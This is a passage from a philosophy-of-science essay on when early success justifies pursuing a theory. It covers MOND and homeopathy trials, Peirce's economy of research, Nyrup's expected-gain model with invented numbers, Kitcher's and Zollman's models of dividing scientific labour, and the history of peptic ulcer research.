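Critics who object that MOND succeeds only in galaxies are partly denying that its success is a reason to pursue it. DiMarco and Khalifa's approach helps here because they evaluate questions instead of theories. MOND's successes are an excellent reason to ask why galaxies follow Milgrom's formula so closely, but a much weaker reason to ask what could replace dark matter throughout the universe. *Is MOND an Emergent Effective Law of a Complex Dark Matter Sector?* treats the formula as a description of how dark matter behaves in galaxies. A physicist who agrees still has to explain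 this behaviour, and McGaugh argues in *Why the search for particle dark matter is really hopeless, part 2* (2026) that no current model of dark matter does so naturally. So even someone who thinks MOND is false as a theory of gravity has a reason to work on the regularities it predicted.

A similar objection to medical trials goes further. The National Lipid Association's *EBM Tools for Practice* describes an imaginary study of what children find under their pillows after losing a tooth. Researchers could record how the money varies with the child's age or home town and get highly significant results without learning anything about the Tooth Fairy. Likewise, patients may really feel better after a homeopathic consultation because someone listened to them for an hour. If a pilot trial did not control for this, its success is a reason to study consultations, not the diluted remedy. The objection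 does not apply to a well-controlled pilot.

Early success is still a reason to pursue a theory with low prior plausibility, but it may not be a sufficient one. In the table, the successful pilot raises the chance that the treatment works, but not by enough to justify the next trial. DiMarco and Khalifa's scheme handles this awkwardly because in it a question either has a feature or lacks it, whereas the dispute is about how much the success counts. Duerr and Fischer similarly object that obligations and prohibitions can override one another but cannot be weighed as costs and benefits can. Fischer asks what scientists should do if they can develop a vaccine only by harming animals, and the two norms alone do not settle this.

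Critics who object both that a theory is implausible and that it conflicts with accepted theory are often counting one fault twice. Homeopathy, for example, is implausible because it contradicts chemistry. Duerr and Wolf make a more specific complaint about MOND, that it is ad hoc. They use Samuel Schindler's account, on which a hypothesis that saves a theory from refutation is ad hoc if neither the theory nor background knowledge gives any good reason to believe it. They judge MOND to be more ad hoc than dark matter, but note that ad hoc hypotheses sometimes turn out to be right. Wolfgang Pauli's proposal of the neutrino was ad hoc, and physicists later found the particle. The planet Vulcan, which Urbain Le Verrier proposed to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, fitted in well with existing astronomy but did not exist. Conflict with accepted theory therefore counts against a theory, but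 a strong enough empirical record can outweigh it. Helbig (2021), in *Sonne und Mond, or, the good, the bad, and the ugly*, takes roughly this position, calling MOND ad hoc but still interesting because nobody disputes the observations behind it.

The clearest reason not to pursue a theory despite its early success is that testing it would take too many resources. In *Researching Magic* (2014), on the blog of the New England Skeptical Society, Novella says that a trial uses researchers' time and the supply of available patients as well as money. Patients who join a trial of reiki may be unavailable for a trial of a treatment more likely to help them. Research on MOND takes far fewer resources, since astronomers can test it on galaxies and stars they are observing for other reasons. The same modest chance of success could justify another analysis of wide binaries but not a trial with thousands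 of patients.

The objection about credibility doesn't depend on doubting the early success either. Gorski and Novella think that trials of implausible treatments have helped pseudoscience enter academic medicine. A clinic can advertise that a university is studying its treatment, and patients may take this to mean that doctors think it works. Patients who do so confuse pursuit with acceptance, which can do harm whether or not the pilot result was genuine. In DiMarco and Khalifa's terms the harm is a bug, but its seriousness depends on how researchers present the trial and whether they publicize a negative result. The harm matters most for treatments that people can already buy. A patient might give up an effective drug because a hospital is testing homeopathy, whereas a misunderstanding about why astronomers study MOND is unlikely to hurt anyone.

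## How much evidence pursuit requires: a decision model

How much evidence a theory needs before it deserves work depends on how much money, time and energy the work would take and on what scientists could learn from it. In 1879 Charles Peirce, a philosopher and government scientist, published a short paper on how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given amount of these resources. According to *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible 1994), Peirce's paper contains an economic model for choosing research projects and may be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Philosophers have since added probabilities to Peirce's idea, which makes it possible to calculate how much evidence pursuit requires in a given case.

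### Peirce's economy of research

Peirce thought that scientists have to economize because hypotheses are easy to propose but hard to test. In his manuscript for a 1903 lecture, hosted on the website FromThePage, he wrote that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while checking even one of them takes a great deal of resources. In Peirce's examples, a physicist who sees something odd in the laboratory could suspect the positions of the planets or a mystical word that the dowager empress of China spoke a year earlier, and nobody could test every such idea. Peirce wrote that if a man claimed to be able to turn lead into gold, his own answer would be that he did not have time to make gold.

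*§23. Economy of Research* (2004), an online edition of a text from about 1896, gives Peirce's reasoning about when to stop research. As knowledge of a subject becomes fuller and more precise, each addition is worth less and takes more resources. Work on any subject therefore stops being worthwhile at some point, and work on some subjects is never worthwhile. Someone with several studies in mind should begin with the one that yields the most for the resources spent, continue until starting another would yield as much, and then carry on both.

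Suppose successive months of work on theory A would add 10, 7, 5 and 3 units of knowledge, and successive months on theory B would add 6, 4 and 2. A scientist with five months should spend the first two on A, the third on B, the fourth on A and the fifth on B. The high yield of the first month on A is a good reason to spend a second month on it, but it does not justify spending all five months on A.

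In *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce applies similar reasoning to a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor, Phoenix, added a distance he had measured very precisely, at great expense, to one that a driver had guessed. If the guess could be wrong by half a kilometre, measuring the rest of the route to the nearest centimetre wastes money. Fischer mentions a recent argument by Alisa Bokulich and Matthew Brewer that Peirce's economy concerned which data to collect, not which theories to pursue. This reading fits the survey, but by 1903 Peirce was plainly applying the idea to hypotheses as well.

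### Putting the idea into a formula

Fischer expresses the worth of pursuing a research project R as

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R),

where EEG(R) is the project's expected epistemic gain and C(R) is its cost. The expected epistemic gain is an average of what scientists would learn from each possible outcome, in which likelier outcomes count for more. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, counts new theories, newly discovered phenomena and repetitions of earlier studies as gains, along with indirect benefits such as better methods and trained researchers. The costs include moral hazards as well as money.

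To calculate anything, one has to say what the outcomes are. Nyrup does this for a single hypothesis, h, in what he calls the Simple Model. Consider a scientist who at present suspends judgement about h. After working on it, she will accept it, reject it or still suspend judgement, and h is either true or false, so there are six possible outcomes. If she still suspends judgement, she has gained nothing that the model counts. The other four outcomes give

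expected gain = p × (a₁ × value of accepting a truth + r₁ × value of rejecting a truth) + (1 − p) × (a₀ × value of accepting a falsehood + r₀ × value of rejecting a falsehood).

Here p is the probability that h is true. If h is true, a₁ and r₁ are the chances that the research will lead the scientist to accept or reject it. If h is false, those chances are a₀ and r₀. Each value is a gain or loss compared with suspending judgement. Nyrup assumes only that accepting a truth and rejecting a falsehood are gains, and that the two kinds of mistake are losses.

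Allan Franklin concluded from his studies of physics that decisions about pursuit depend on how interesting, plausible and easy to test a hypothesis is. In the formula, the values represent interest, p represents plausibility, and the four chances represent ease of testing. Separating the chances is useful because a test can be good at detecting a false hypothesis but poor at establishing a true one, or can often give misleading results. Those who equate the worth of pursuing a hypothesis with its plausibility consider only p, while Nyrup's argument about explanatory power concerned only the value of accepting a true hypothesis.

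### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers for a hypothesis that would be well worth knowing if true and a fairly reliable test of it.

| Outcome | Gain over suspending judgement | Chance of this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting h when it is true | 10 | 0.6 if h is true |
| Rejecting h when it is true | −50 | 0.01 if h is true |
| Accepting h when it is false | −90 | 0.005 if h is false |
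| Rejecting h when it is false | 2 | 0.475 if h is false |

If h is true, the research has an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 5.5. If h is false, the expected gain is 0.475 × 2 − 0.005 × 90 = 0.5. The scientist does not know which is the case, so her expected gain is

5.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 5p.

She could also accept h without doing the research. Her expected gain would then be 10p − 90(1 − p), or 100p − 90, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. She could reject h without doing the research if p were below about 0.04. Between these values she should suspend judgement, but she still has to decide whether to work on h in the meantime.

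| Decision | Probability of h must be above |
|---|---|
| Accept h now | 0.9 |
| Pursue h at a cost of 3 | 0.5 |
| Pursue h at a cost of 1 | 0.1 |

Pursuit requires a lower probability than acceptance in both cases, by 0.4 in one and 0.8 in the other. The cases differ only in the price of the experiment; the hypothesis and the evidence for it are the same. So evidence that falls short of what acceptance requires can still justify pursuit, but how far short it can fall depends on the price of the experiment.

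The threshold for acceptance is high mainly because the example assigns such a large loss to accepting a false hypothesis. If that loss were 30 instead of 90, with everything else unchanged, acceptance would require a probability of only 0.75. Pursuit at a cost of 3 would require about 0.47, almost the same as before. The size of the loss matters much less for pursuit because the research leads to the acceptance of a false hypothesis only once in 200 times. Accepting a hypothesis now offers no such protection, which is the main reason pursuit requires a lower probability.

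Strict standards of acceptance can still make pursuit harder to justify by increasing the resources it requires. *On “The Economy of Research”* (2018) points out that scientists have to estimate both the resources they need for testing and what the standards of acceptability require. Particle physicists, for example, generally need nearly three times as much data for a real effect to reach five standard deviations, their usual standard for a discovery, as for it to reach three.

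### What an early success adds

Suppose h has a probability of 0.1, and then one of its predictions comes true. If this result was about four times as likely with h true as with h false, the probability of h rises to about 0.3, and the expected gain from further research rises from 1 to 2. If the research costs 1, the scientist had no more reason to pursue h than to leave it alone before the result, and now she has a clear reason to pursue it. If the research costs 3, the cost still exceeds the expected gain, but by less than before.

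How much a success raises the probability depends on how surprising it was. Peirce wrote that a fulfilled prediction has more force the further it departs from what people would have expected without the hypothesis (*Collected Papers*, volume 7, reproduced on isidore.co). He thought the wave theory of light was in a weak position before James Clerk Maxwell because its successes mostly concerned the kinds of phenomena that had suggested it, though he seems to have overlooked Fresnel's bright spot. Maxwell noticed that the speed of light matched a constant from the study of electricity, and proposed that light is an electromagnetic vibration. This led to predictions of a different kind, including radio waves and the pressure of light. Peirce added that nobody could measure the force of such successes exactly.

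An early success can also raise the expected gain from pursuing h without making h more probable. Suppose the scientist at first doubted that anyone could derive testable results from h, and put the chance that pursuit would end in acceptance, if h is true, at 0.3. If the success raises her estimate to 0.6 while the probability of h stays at 0.1, the expected gain rises from 0.7 to 1. Bohr's hydrogen calculation probably encouraged physicists partly in this way.

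The formula leaves out another effect because it holds the four chances fixed as p changes. In the example, the result that would lead the scientist to accept h is 120 times as likely if h is true as if it is false. That result would raise a probability of 0.1 to about 0.93, which is enough for acceptance, but it would raise a probability of 0.05 only to about 0.86, so she should continue to suspend judgement. A modest early success may therefore make it possible for the next experiment to justify accepting h. This effect also means that the straight line 0.5 + 5p is reliable only over a middle range of probabilities, which includes the thresholds for pursuit in the table.

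### Why an improbable hypothesis may be the better one to test

More support does not always strengthen the case for pursuit. Suppose the scientist can still show fairly easily that h is false, but has little hope of establishing it, so that the chance of accepting h if it is true falls from 0.6 to 0.05. The expected gain if h is true is now 0.05 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 0. If h is false it is still 0.5. The total is therefore

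0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.5p.

An early success that raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 now cuts the expected gain from 0.25 to 0.20. The success is still just as good evidence that the theory is true, but it makes a refutation, the only useful result, less likely. The effect here is small and would matter only for research that needs very few resources. Lavoisier's claim that all acids contain oxygen was somewhat like this. A single acid without oxygen would refute it, but no list of acids that contain oxygen could establish it conclusively.

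A higher probability strengthens the case for pursuit only if scientists expect to gain more from the research if h is true than if it is false. In the example, this holds if their chance of accepting h, if it is true, is above 0.1. The plausibility view describes such cases well enough, but it fails when a test is much better at refuting a hypothesis than at establishing it.

Karl Popper's advice to scientists makes sense in this light. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934), he argued that observations can refute a theory but can never give scientists a reason to think it true, or even probable. He still wanted them to prefer theories that rule out as much as possible, which are usually the less probable ones. For example, the hypothesis that all planets move in circles is less probable than the hypothesis that they move in ellipses, since a circle is only one kind of ellipse. But the circle hypothesis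 rules out more, because any observation that would refute the ellipse hypothesis would refute it too, and some observations would refute only the circle hypothesis.

Nyrup suggests that Popper's preference for less probable theories is best understood as advice about what to test. It sounds absurd as advice about what to believe. If no evidence can justify accepting a theory, both chances of acceptance in the model are zero. With the other numbers from the example, the expected gain is then 0.95 − 1.45p, where p is the theory's probability. The gain falls from about 0.8 when p is 0.1 to about 0.2 when p is 0.5, so scientists who can learn only from refutations should look for theories they have a good chance of refuting.

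For this to work, Nyrup has to set aside Popper's view that every universal theory has a probability of zero, since on that view no universal theory is less probable than another. Popper also denied that successful predictions make a theory more probable, so he would not have agreed that an early success is a reason to stop.

Peirce reached a similar conclusion without Popper's scepticism. He believed that scientists can eventually have good reasons to accept a hypothesis, but he thought the best one to try is often the one they can "most readily" refute if it is false. This mattered far more to him than the "trifling merit" of being likely. He compared research to the game of twenty questions, in which a good question narrows the possibilities whatever the answer is. Refuting a false hypothesis lets scientists move on to others. A simple hypothesis can be useful even when it fails, because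 scientists can see more easily how the results differ from its predictions and so how to improve on it.

Peirce also considered the time a test takes. Suppose that it takes one month to refute a hypothesis if it is false and 20 months to establish it if it is true. If the probability that it is true is p, the expected time is 1 + 19p months, which is 2.9 months at a probability of 0.1 and 10.5 months at 0.5. An improbable hypothesis of this kind will probably take little time to test, and will take longer only if it is true. But Peirce allowed that an objectively probable hypothesis may also deserve an early trial, because trying it first may save effort in the long run.

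Some experiments are worth doing almost regardless of how probable the hypothesis is. Duerr and Fischer cite the search for the Higgs boson, for which physicists had a "no-lose theorem". If the Large Hadron Collider did not find the particle, some other new phenomenon had to appear at the energies it could reach, because otherwise the theory would violate unitarity, the requirement that the probabilities of all possible results of a collision add up to one. In the constructed example, rejecting a falsehood is worth only 2. If it were worth about 12.5, the expected gain would be about 5.5 at every value of p, and an early success would barely affect whether to do the experiment.

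### Doubt about a theory that scientists already accept

The scientist in the example began by suspending judgement. If she already accepts h, further research can benefit her only by revealing a mistake, so she has less to gain the more confident she is.

With the same values as before, she loses 10 if she stops accepting a true h and suspends judgement instead. If h is false, the same change frees her from a mistake that was costing her 90. Suppose that a new experiment would make her suspend judgement 4 per cent of the time if h is true and 50 per cent of the time if it is false, and would otherwise leave her view unchanged. Her expected gain is

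−0.4p + 45(1 − p).

At a probability of 0.99, the expected gain is only about 0.05, so an experiment that costs 1 is not worth doing. If an anomaly lowers the probability to 0.95, the expected gain rises to about 1.87 and the experiment is worth doing. She is still entitled to accept h, since 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.9, so doubt can justify studying a theory further even when it doesn't justify giving the theory up.

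Physicists began to pursue the fifth force partly because some experiments seemed to show a departure from Newton's law of gravitation. These results gave the new force some plausibility, and they also gave physicists a reason to test Newton's law again at distances where they had thought it secure. A new theory's success often counts slightly against an old theory, so someone who has no interest in the new theory may still have a reason to find out whether the success is genuine.

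Peirce followed a rule of this kind in deciding what to study. He said he was not absolutely certain that twice two is four, but he felt no doubt about it and saw no point in trying to feel exactly the right amount. He put his energy into subjects about which he had "considerable doubts" and left very small doubts until later. In the model, this is sensible for a theory that scientists accept, provided that the doubtful subject also matters and they have some way to reduce the doubt.

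### Knowledge and money

Subtracting a cost from a gain makes sense only if both are in the same units, and nobody knows how many dollars it is worth to learn that a hypothesis is true. Peirce's partial answer was that some knowledge saves scientists the expense of getting other knowledge, and they can value it by what it saves. A better measurement of the electron's charge, for instance, might spare several laboratories from making their own. But this method can't put a dollar value on the understanding that all the other work is supposed to lead to.

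Nyrup considers two ways of avoiding the subtraction. One is to divide the expected gain by the cost and pursue the hypothesis with the highest ratio. This doesn't require a common unit, but it can change the ranking. If one project has a gain of 1 and a cost of 0.4, and another has a gain of 3 and a cost of 2, the second ranks higher by subtraction (1 against 0.6) and the first ranks higher by division (2.5 against 1.5). Division also gives absurd results when the expected gain is negative. A project with a gain of −2 has a ratio of −2 at a cost of 1 and −0.5 at a cost of 4, so a higher cost improves its ranking.

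Nyrup prefers to treat the budget as a fixed limit, within which scientists choose the set of hypotheses with the highest expected gain. This method allows for cases where two results are worth more together than separately, or where work on one hypothesis makes another easier to test. Peirce had made the related point that scientists should study each of two subjects less if knowledge of one can replace knowledge of the other, and more if each is useful only with the other. A funder can use this method to decide how to divide money already set aside for research, but not how much to set aside. The method also requires comparing gains in different fields, and Fischer doubts that, say, an experiment in physics can always be meaningfully compared with one in biology.

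Costs may also be hard to foresee. Construction of the Superconducting Super Collider in Waxahachie, Texas, began in 1991 and stopped in 1993, after its projected cost had risen sharply. Fischer reports one physicist's view that the project would have succeeded at Fermilab, near Chicago, which already had accelerators and people who knew how to run them. Whether or not that is right, the collider was meant to test the same physics at either site. A mistaken cost estimate can therefore make a judgement of pursuit-worthiness wrong even if every probability in it was reasonable.

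### Outcomes that nobody has listed

The model requires a complete list of outcomes, but research sometimes produces one that was not on the list. In 1965, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were trying to get rid of background noise in their radio antenna. The noise turned out to be the cosmic microwave background, a discovery that no estimate of the antenna's potential contribution to science had included. Fischer suggests that scientists can prepare for such surprises by building instruments that detect many kinds of signal and that they can adjust in many ways. This is good advice about equipment, but it does not tell scientists what probability to give an outcome they have not thought of.

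Scientists can also foresee a result but misjudge its value. The discovery of the Higgs boson confirmed the Standard Model, as many physicists had expected, but disappointed those who had hoped it would reveal something beyond the model. An experiment may even change the standards by which people judge it. Galileo's telescope observations did not seem worth making by the standards of Aristotelian physics, but they helped replace it with a physics whose standards made them worthwhile. Some research has value that doesn't depend on any particular result. A genome database may prove most useful years later, when someone combines it with other data to answer a question nobody had asked when biologists built it.

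Not all of these problems require more exact numbers. Peirce remarked that it made no difference to his conduct whether the proper degree of doubt about something was 3/8 or 5/13. In the constructed example, that difference in the probability of h would change the expected gain by about 0.05, which matters only if the decision was already very close. Nyrup uses the model to show how the considerations trade off against one another. He does not claim that scientists calculate expected gains, or that they would do better if they tried. An argument that early success always strengthens the case for pursuit is mistaken whatever the exact values are, because for some possible values it does not.

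### Hypotheses and research programmes

The Simple Model works best for a specific claim that scientists could one day accept or reject. A research programme is harder to fit into the model because it also includes methods and unfinished ideas, and it may be unclear what it would mean for the whole programme to be true. Those who doubt that science aims at truth can partly adapt the model. If they want theories that get the observable facts right, they can let p be the probability that h does so and leave the rest unchanged.

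Laudan's view requires a larger change to the model, because he values solving a problem whether or not the theory is true. Nyrup suggests that someone who shares this view could estimate how much problem-solving each programme is likely to achieve and compare the totals. An early success would then matter as a sign of further solutions, not as evidence of truth. But the estimate would depend on how quickly each programme's remaining problems can be solved, which again raises all the difficulties of judging a theory by its track record.

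Research on a hypothesis may also leave scientists with better instruments, new evidence or a better hypothesis, even if the original is false. Peirce thought scientists should always consider "what will happen when the hypothesis breaks down". One could include these benefits in the Simple Model's value for rejecting a falsehood, but Nyrup thinks this would only hide several different considerations in one number. Listing every later theory that might come out of the research, with its own probability and successors, would be hopeless.

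This is a serious omission in a case like Bohr's, where much of the model's value lay in its later revisions. A calculation that assigned a low probability to the original model and a small reward to refuting it would have greatly underestimated the case for working on it. Nyrup proposes taking h to be the looser idea behind the model, which makes h more probable but does little to help estimate the value of later discoveries. In 1913 nobody could have described the quantum mechanics that physicists would develop in the 1920s, let alone estimated its value.

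## Whether a whole community should follow early success

A scientist's expected gain from working on a theory also depends on how many other people are working on it. A hundred chemists might each have a good reason to join the programme with the best early results. If they all do, nobody will find out whether a rival would have done better.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the phlogiston theory had a degree of support of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry had 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the two figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch to Lavoisier's as soon as they heard the result. Kitcher thinks that anyone directing chemistry as a whole would want some chemists to keep working on the phlogiston theory. He is also grateful that Alexander du Toit went on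 developing continental drift in the 1930s, after geophysicists had apparently shown that no force could move the continents.

### Dividing a hundred chemists between two methods

Kitcher's model concerns chemists who want to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is

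p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance it would have with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods will work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two. If there are N chemists, this sum is highest when the number using the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the limits are 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models. Then n is (5 + 0.69)/0.1, or about 57.

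| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 95 | 5 | 66.1% |
| 72 | 28 | 81.0% |
| 57 | 43 | 83.0% |

The best split of chemists between X-rays and model building is close to even, although X-rays are twice as promising. The hundredth chemist to use X-rays raises the community's chance of success by only about 0.02 percentage points, while the first to build models raises it by about 1.5 points.

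In Kitcher's story, all the chemists use X-rays and never find the structure, which only model-building could have revealed. Chemists who wanted a prize would have done better, because some would have switched to models. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, each of 100 chemists using X-rays has about a 0.6 per cent chance of winning, while one who switches to models has about a 1.5 per cent chance. In the example, nobody gains by switching once 72 are using X-rays and 28 are building models, which is nearly as good for the community as the best split.

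Ambition doesn't always help in this way. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people use them. A single chemist who switches to such a method gains almost nothing, so a large community may stay with one method even though everyone would benefit if some of its members switched. His remedy is for the head of a laboratory to switch and take the graduate students along.

Kitcher also applies the model to a choice between two theories, one of which is true. If everyone works on the same theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides, it gains u₂, a smaller amount, if the true theory overcomes its present problems, which has a probability p. When both theories have enough workers to realize their prospects, dividing is better if

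p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁,

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the stronger and weaker theories are true. Suppose u₁ is 10, u₂ is 6 and p is 0.5. The left side is then 3. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the right side is 2 and the community should divide. If an early success changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the right side rises to 4 and everyone should work on the stronger theory.

So in this version of the model, early success can justify concentrating all the effort on one theory. But the community decides only once, using probabilities that everyone knows, and counts the gains at one later date. Kitcher leaves out how scientists arrive at those probabilities and what happens to their estimate of a theory once nobody is working on it.

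### Scientists who learn only about what they use

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman considers scientists who can learn about a method only by using it. In his example, four medical researchers are comparing a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both get a discouraging result, each of which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

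If all four hear about both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody favours the new treatment any more, so nobody uses it again, and they get no further evidence that could correct the mistake. The chance of two unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

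In 2010 Zollman published a more general model, in which scientists don't know the success rate of either method. It works as follows:

1. Each scientist starts with two numbers for each method, α and β, which work like remembered successes and failures. The scientist expects the method to succeed at a rate of α/(α + β). Zollman drew these numbers at random between 0 and 4.
2. Each scientist uses whichever method has the higher expected rate and tries it 1,000 times.
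3. Each scientist adds the new successes to α and the new failures to β, and does the same with the results of every colleague they are in contact with.
4. They repeat this for 10,000 rounds. The community succeeds if everyone ends up using the better method.

The two methods' true success rates were 0.5 and 0.499. Nobody in the model tries the method that looks worse just to learn more about it. Zollman thinks this is fairly realistic, because science rewards present successes and each scientist can hope that someone else will explore.

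Zollman compared three patterns of communication. In a cycle, each scientist shares results with two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one member who shares results with everybody. In a complete network, everybody shares results with everybody. The cycle was the most reliable and the complete network the least. In simulations of the 2007 version with ten scientists, about 97 per cent of cycles settled on the better method, compared with about 89 per cent of complete networks.

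Complete networks reach agreement much faster but make more mistakes, in both cases because everyone hears about every result. After an unlucky run of results, everyone may give up the better method at once. In a cycle, only a few people hear about the unlucky run, and others go on using the method long enough for better results to appear. Zollman also examined every possible network of up to six scientists. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the community in two. The five fastest had nearly every possible link.

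In this model, if luck makes the worse method look excellent early on, scientists use it more, and the extra trials bring their estimate back towards its true rate. But if early bad luck makes the better method look poor, they stop using it, and their estimate stays too low. A community can therefore settle permanently on the worse method only if it goes on underestimating the one it has given up. In the 2007 version, where scientists already understood the old method, communities always abandoned a new method that was worse, whatever their pattern of communication.

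Stubborn scientists can also keep a method in use. Suppose a scientist begins with an α of 3 and a β of 1, and so expects a success rate of 75 per cent. After 500 successes in 1,000 trials, she expects 503/1,004, or about 50 per cent. A more stubborn scientist, who begins with 3,000 and 1,000, also expects 75 per cent at first, but the same results lower her expectation only to 3,500/5,000, or 70 per cent.

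In communities of seven scientists, Zollman varied the upper limit on the numbers that set their starting beliefs. When the limit was about 3,000, the three networks did almost equally well. When starting beliefs could be more extreme, the complete network did by far the best, because its members kept both methods in use for long enough and then shared enough evidence to change their minds. Scientists in the sparser networks often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends.

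### How often communication does harm

The effect depends heavily on how hard it is to tell the methods apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the 2007 model with many other parameter values. With ten scientists, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was less than 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time rather than 50.1 per cent. At 52.5 per cent, the advantage had disappeared.

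In 1,000 trials of a method that succeeds half the time, the observed success rate typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points through chance alone. Zollman's methods differ by only 0.1 of a point, so one batch of results is very weak evidence of which is better. If they differed by 2.5 points, a seriously misleading batch would be much less common, and several scientists sharing results would rarely be misled together.

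Larger communities also have less need to restrict communication. When Rosenstock and colleagues simulated 100 scientists with the original success rates, 99.12 per cent of complete networks settled on the better method, compared with 100 per cent of cycles. But the cycles took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete networks took 20, a delay few people would accept for less than one percentage point of extra reliability.

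The paper recommends other remedies for hard problems. Scientists can keep testing the less promising method some of the time, or require a certain amount of data before they reject it. Both keep the alternative under consideration without hiding evidence from anyone. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) also treats restricted communication as one of several ways to avoid agreeing too early, along with stronger prior beliefs and different methods of learning. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the known ways to improve a group's solutions work by prolonging its disagreement.

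Experiments with people have given mixed results. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes one by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups did better even on complex problems. In another, by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, groups that communicated intermittently could outperform those that communicated constantly. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a third, in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. The need for some lasting variety therefore has better support than the idea that scientists should talk to each other less.

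Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated chemists who could believe in phlogiston or oxygen. Half observed how much gas burning substances took up, and half observed how the weight of the solid changed, which was stronger evidence for oxygen. When the chemists shared only what each theory predicted, those who observed gas went on favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Sharing opinions helped here, but these chemists received the same observations whatever they believed. Zollman's scientists stop getting evidence about a method when they give it up, which makes agreeing too early dangerous.

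### Copying the theories that look best

Scientists also borrow ideas from colleagues whose theories seem to be doing well. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of communities that do this to different degrees. Each simulated scientist gathers data from an artificial world and fits a small neural network to them as its theory. Those whose theories fit poorly then copy parts of other scientists' theories. Because the researchers built the world, they could compare how good a theory looked to the simulated scientists with how well it described the world.

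In communities that strongly favoured theories that looked successful, the worst theories were better but the best were not as good. The strength of this preference had a correlation of 0.36 with the quality of the worst quarter of theories, −0.57 with the quality of the best quarter, and only −0.05 with average quality. Scientists dropped poor theories efficiently, but they explored fewer possibilities because the theories within each community became much more alike. In more complex worlds, they also overestimated their theories by more.

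This is direct evidence against copying whatever looks best, at least in an artificial world, but it concerns a weak kind of success. The simulated scientists judged a theory by how well it fitted the data they had used to build it. A theory can fit those data well by overfitting, and Louis and Dubova found that theories with more adjustable parts gave a more misleading impression of success. A community that followed theories with successful novel predictions would have a better guide, though it could still become too uniform.

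### Peptic ulcers

Zollman's main historical example is peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the stomach or upper intestine. In the 1870s some doctors suggested that bacteria caused ulcers, and others began to blame excess acid. Several researchers saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals before 1900, but the acid theory led to treatments. By 1910 doctors had a slogan, "no acid, no ulcer", and in 1915 they reported that antacids relieved the symptoms. In 1943 the surgeon Lester Dragstedt and a colleague introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve that controls acid release. It seemed to work, and it remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

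In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people in which he found no bacteria in the stomach lining. He concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination. But he had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, and a silver stain would have revealed them. On the usual account, his study ended research on the bacterial theory for more than twenty years. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

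By 1978 specialists were reporting that acid treatments controlled ulcers but didn't cure them, because the symptoms came back when treatment stopped. The following year the Australian pathologist Robin Warren used a silver stain and saw spiral bacteria in a patient's stomach. He and Barry Marshall published their findings in 1983 and 1984, but most specialists still believed that bacteria could not live in the stomach. In frustration, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, fell ill and treated himself with antibiotics. Other researchers later repeated the pair's results. Doctors now treat most ulcers caused by this bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, with antibiotics, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

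Zollman thinks each scientist was reasonable to trust a large and careful study. He thinks the damage came from how many people read and believed it, just as an unlucky result does the most damage in a complete network.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was much bacterial research for Palmer's study to end. They searched 162 English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those only included them in a list. The word "acid", alone or as part of a longer word, appeared in 145. If most researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory, Palmer's study cannot have been the main reason.

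The paper describes several other reasons. In the early twentieth century, Fenton Turck and Edward Rosenow each blamed the wrong bacteria, and other researchers could not reproduce their results. Rosenow also thought the infection began around the mouth and recommended removing infected tissue there, which was dangerous and impractical. Meanwhile, vagotomy was helping patients, and many doctors had come to blame stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Researchers who found bacteria in stomachs usually treated them as a consequence of the ulcer. Many also thought that ulcers had several causes, so they were not simply choosing between acid and bacteria.

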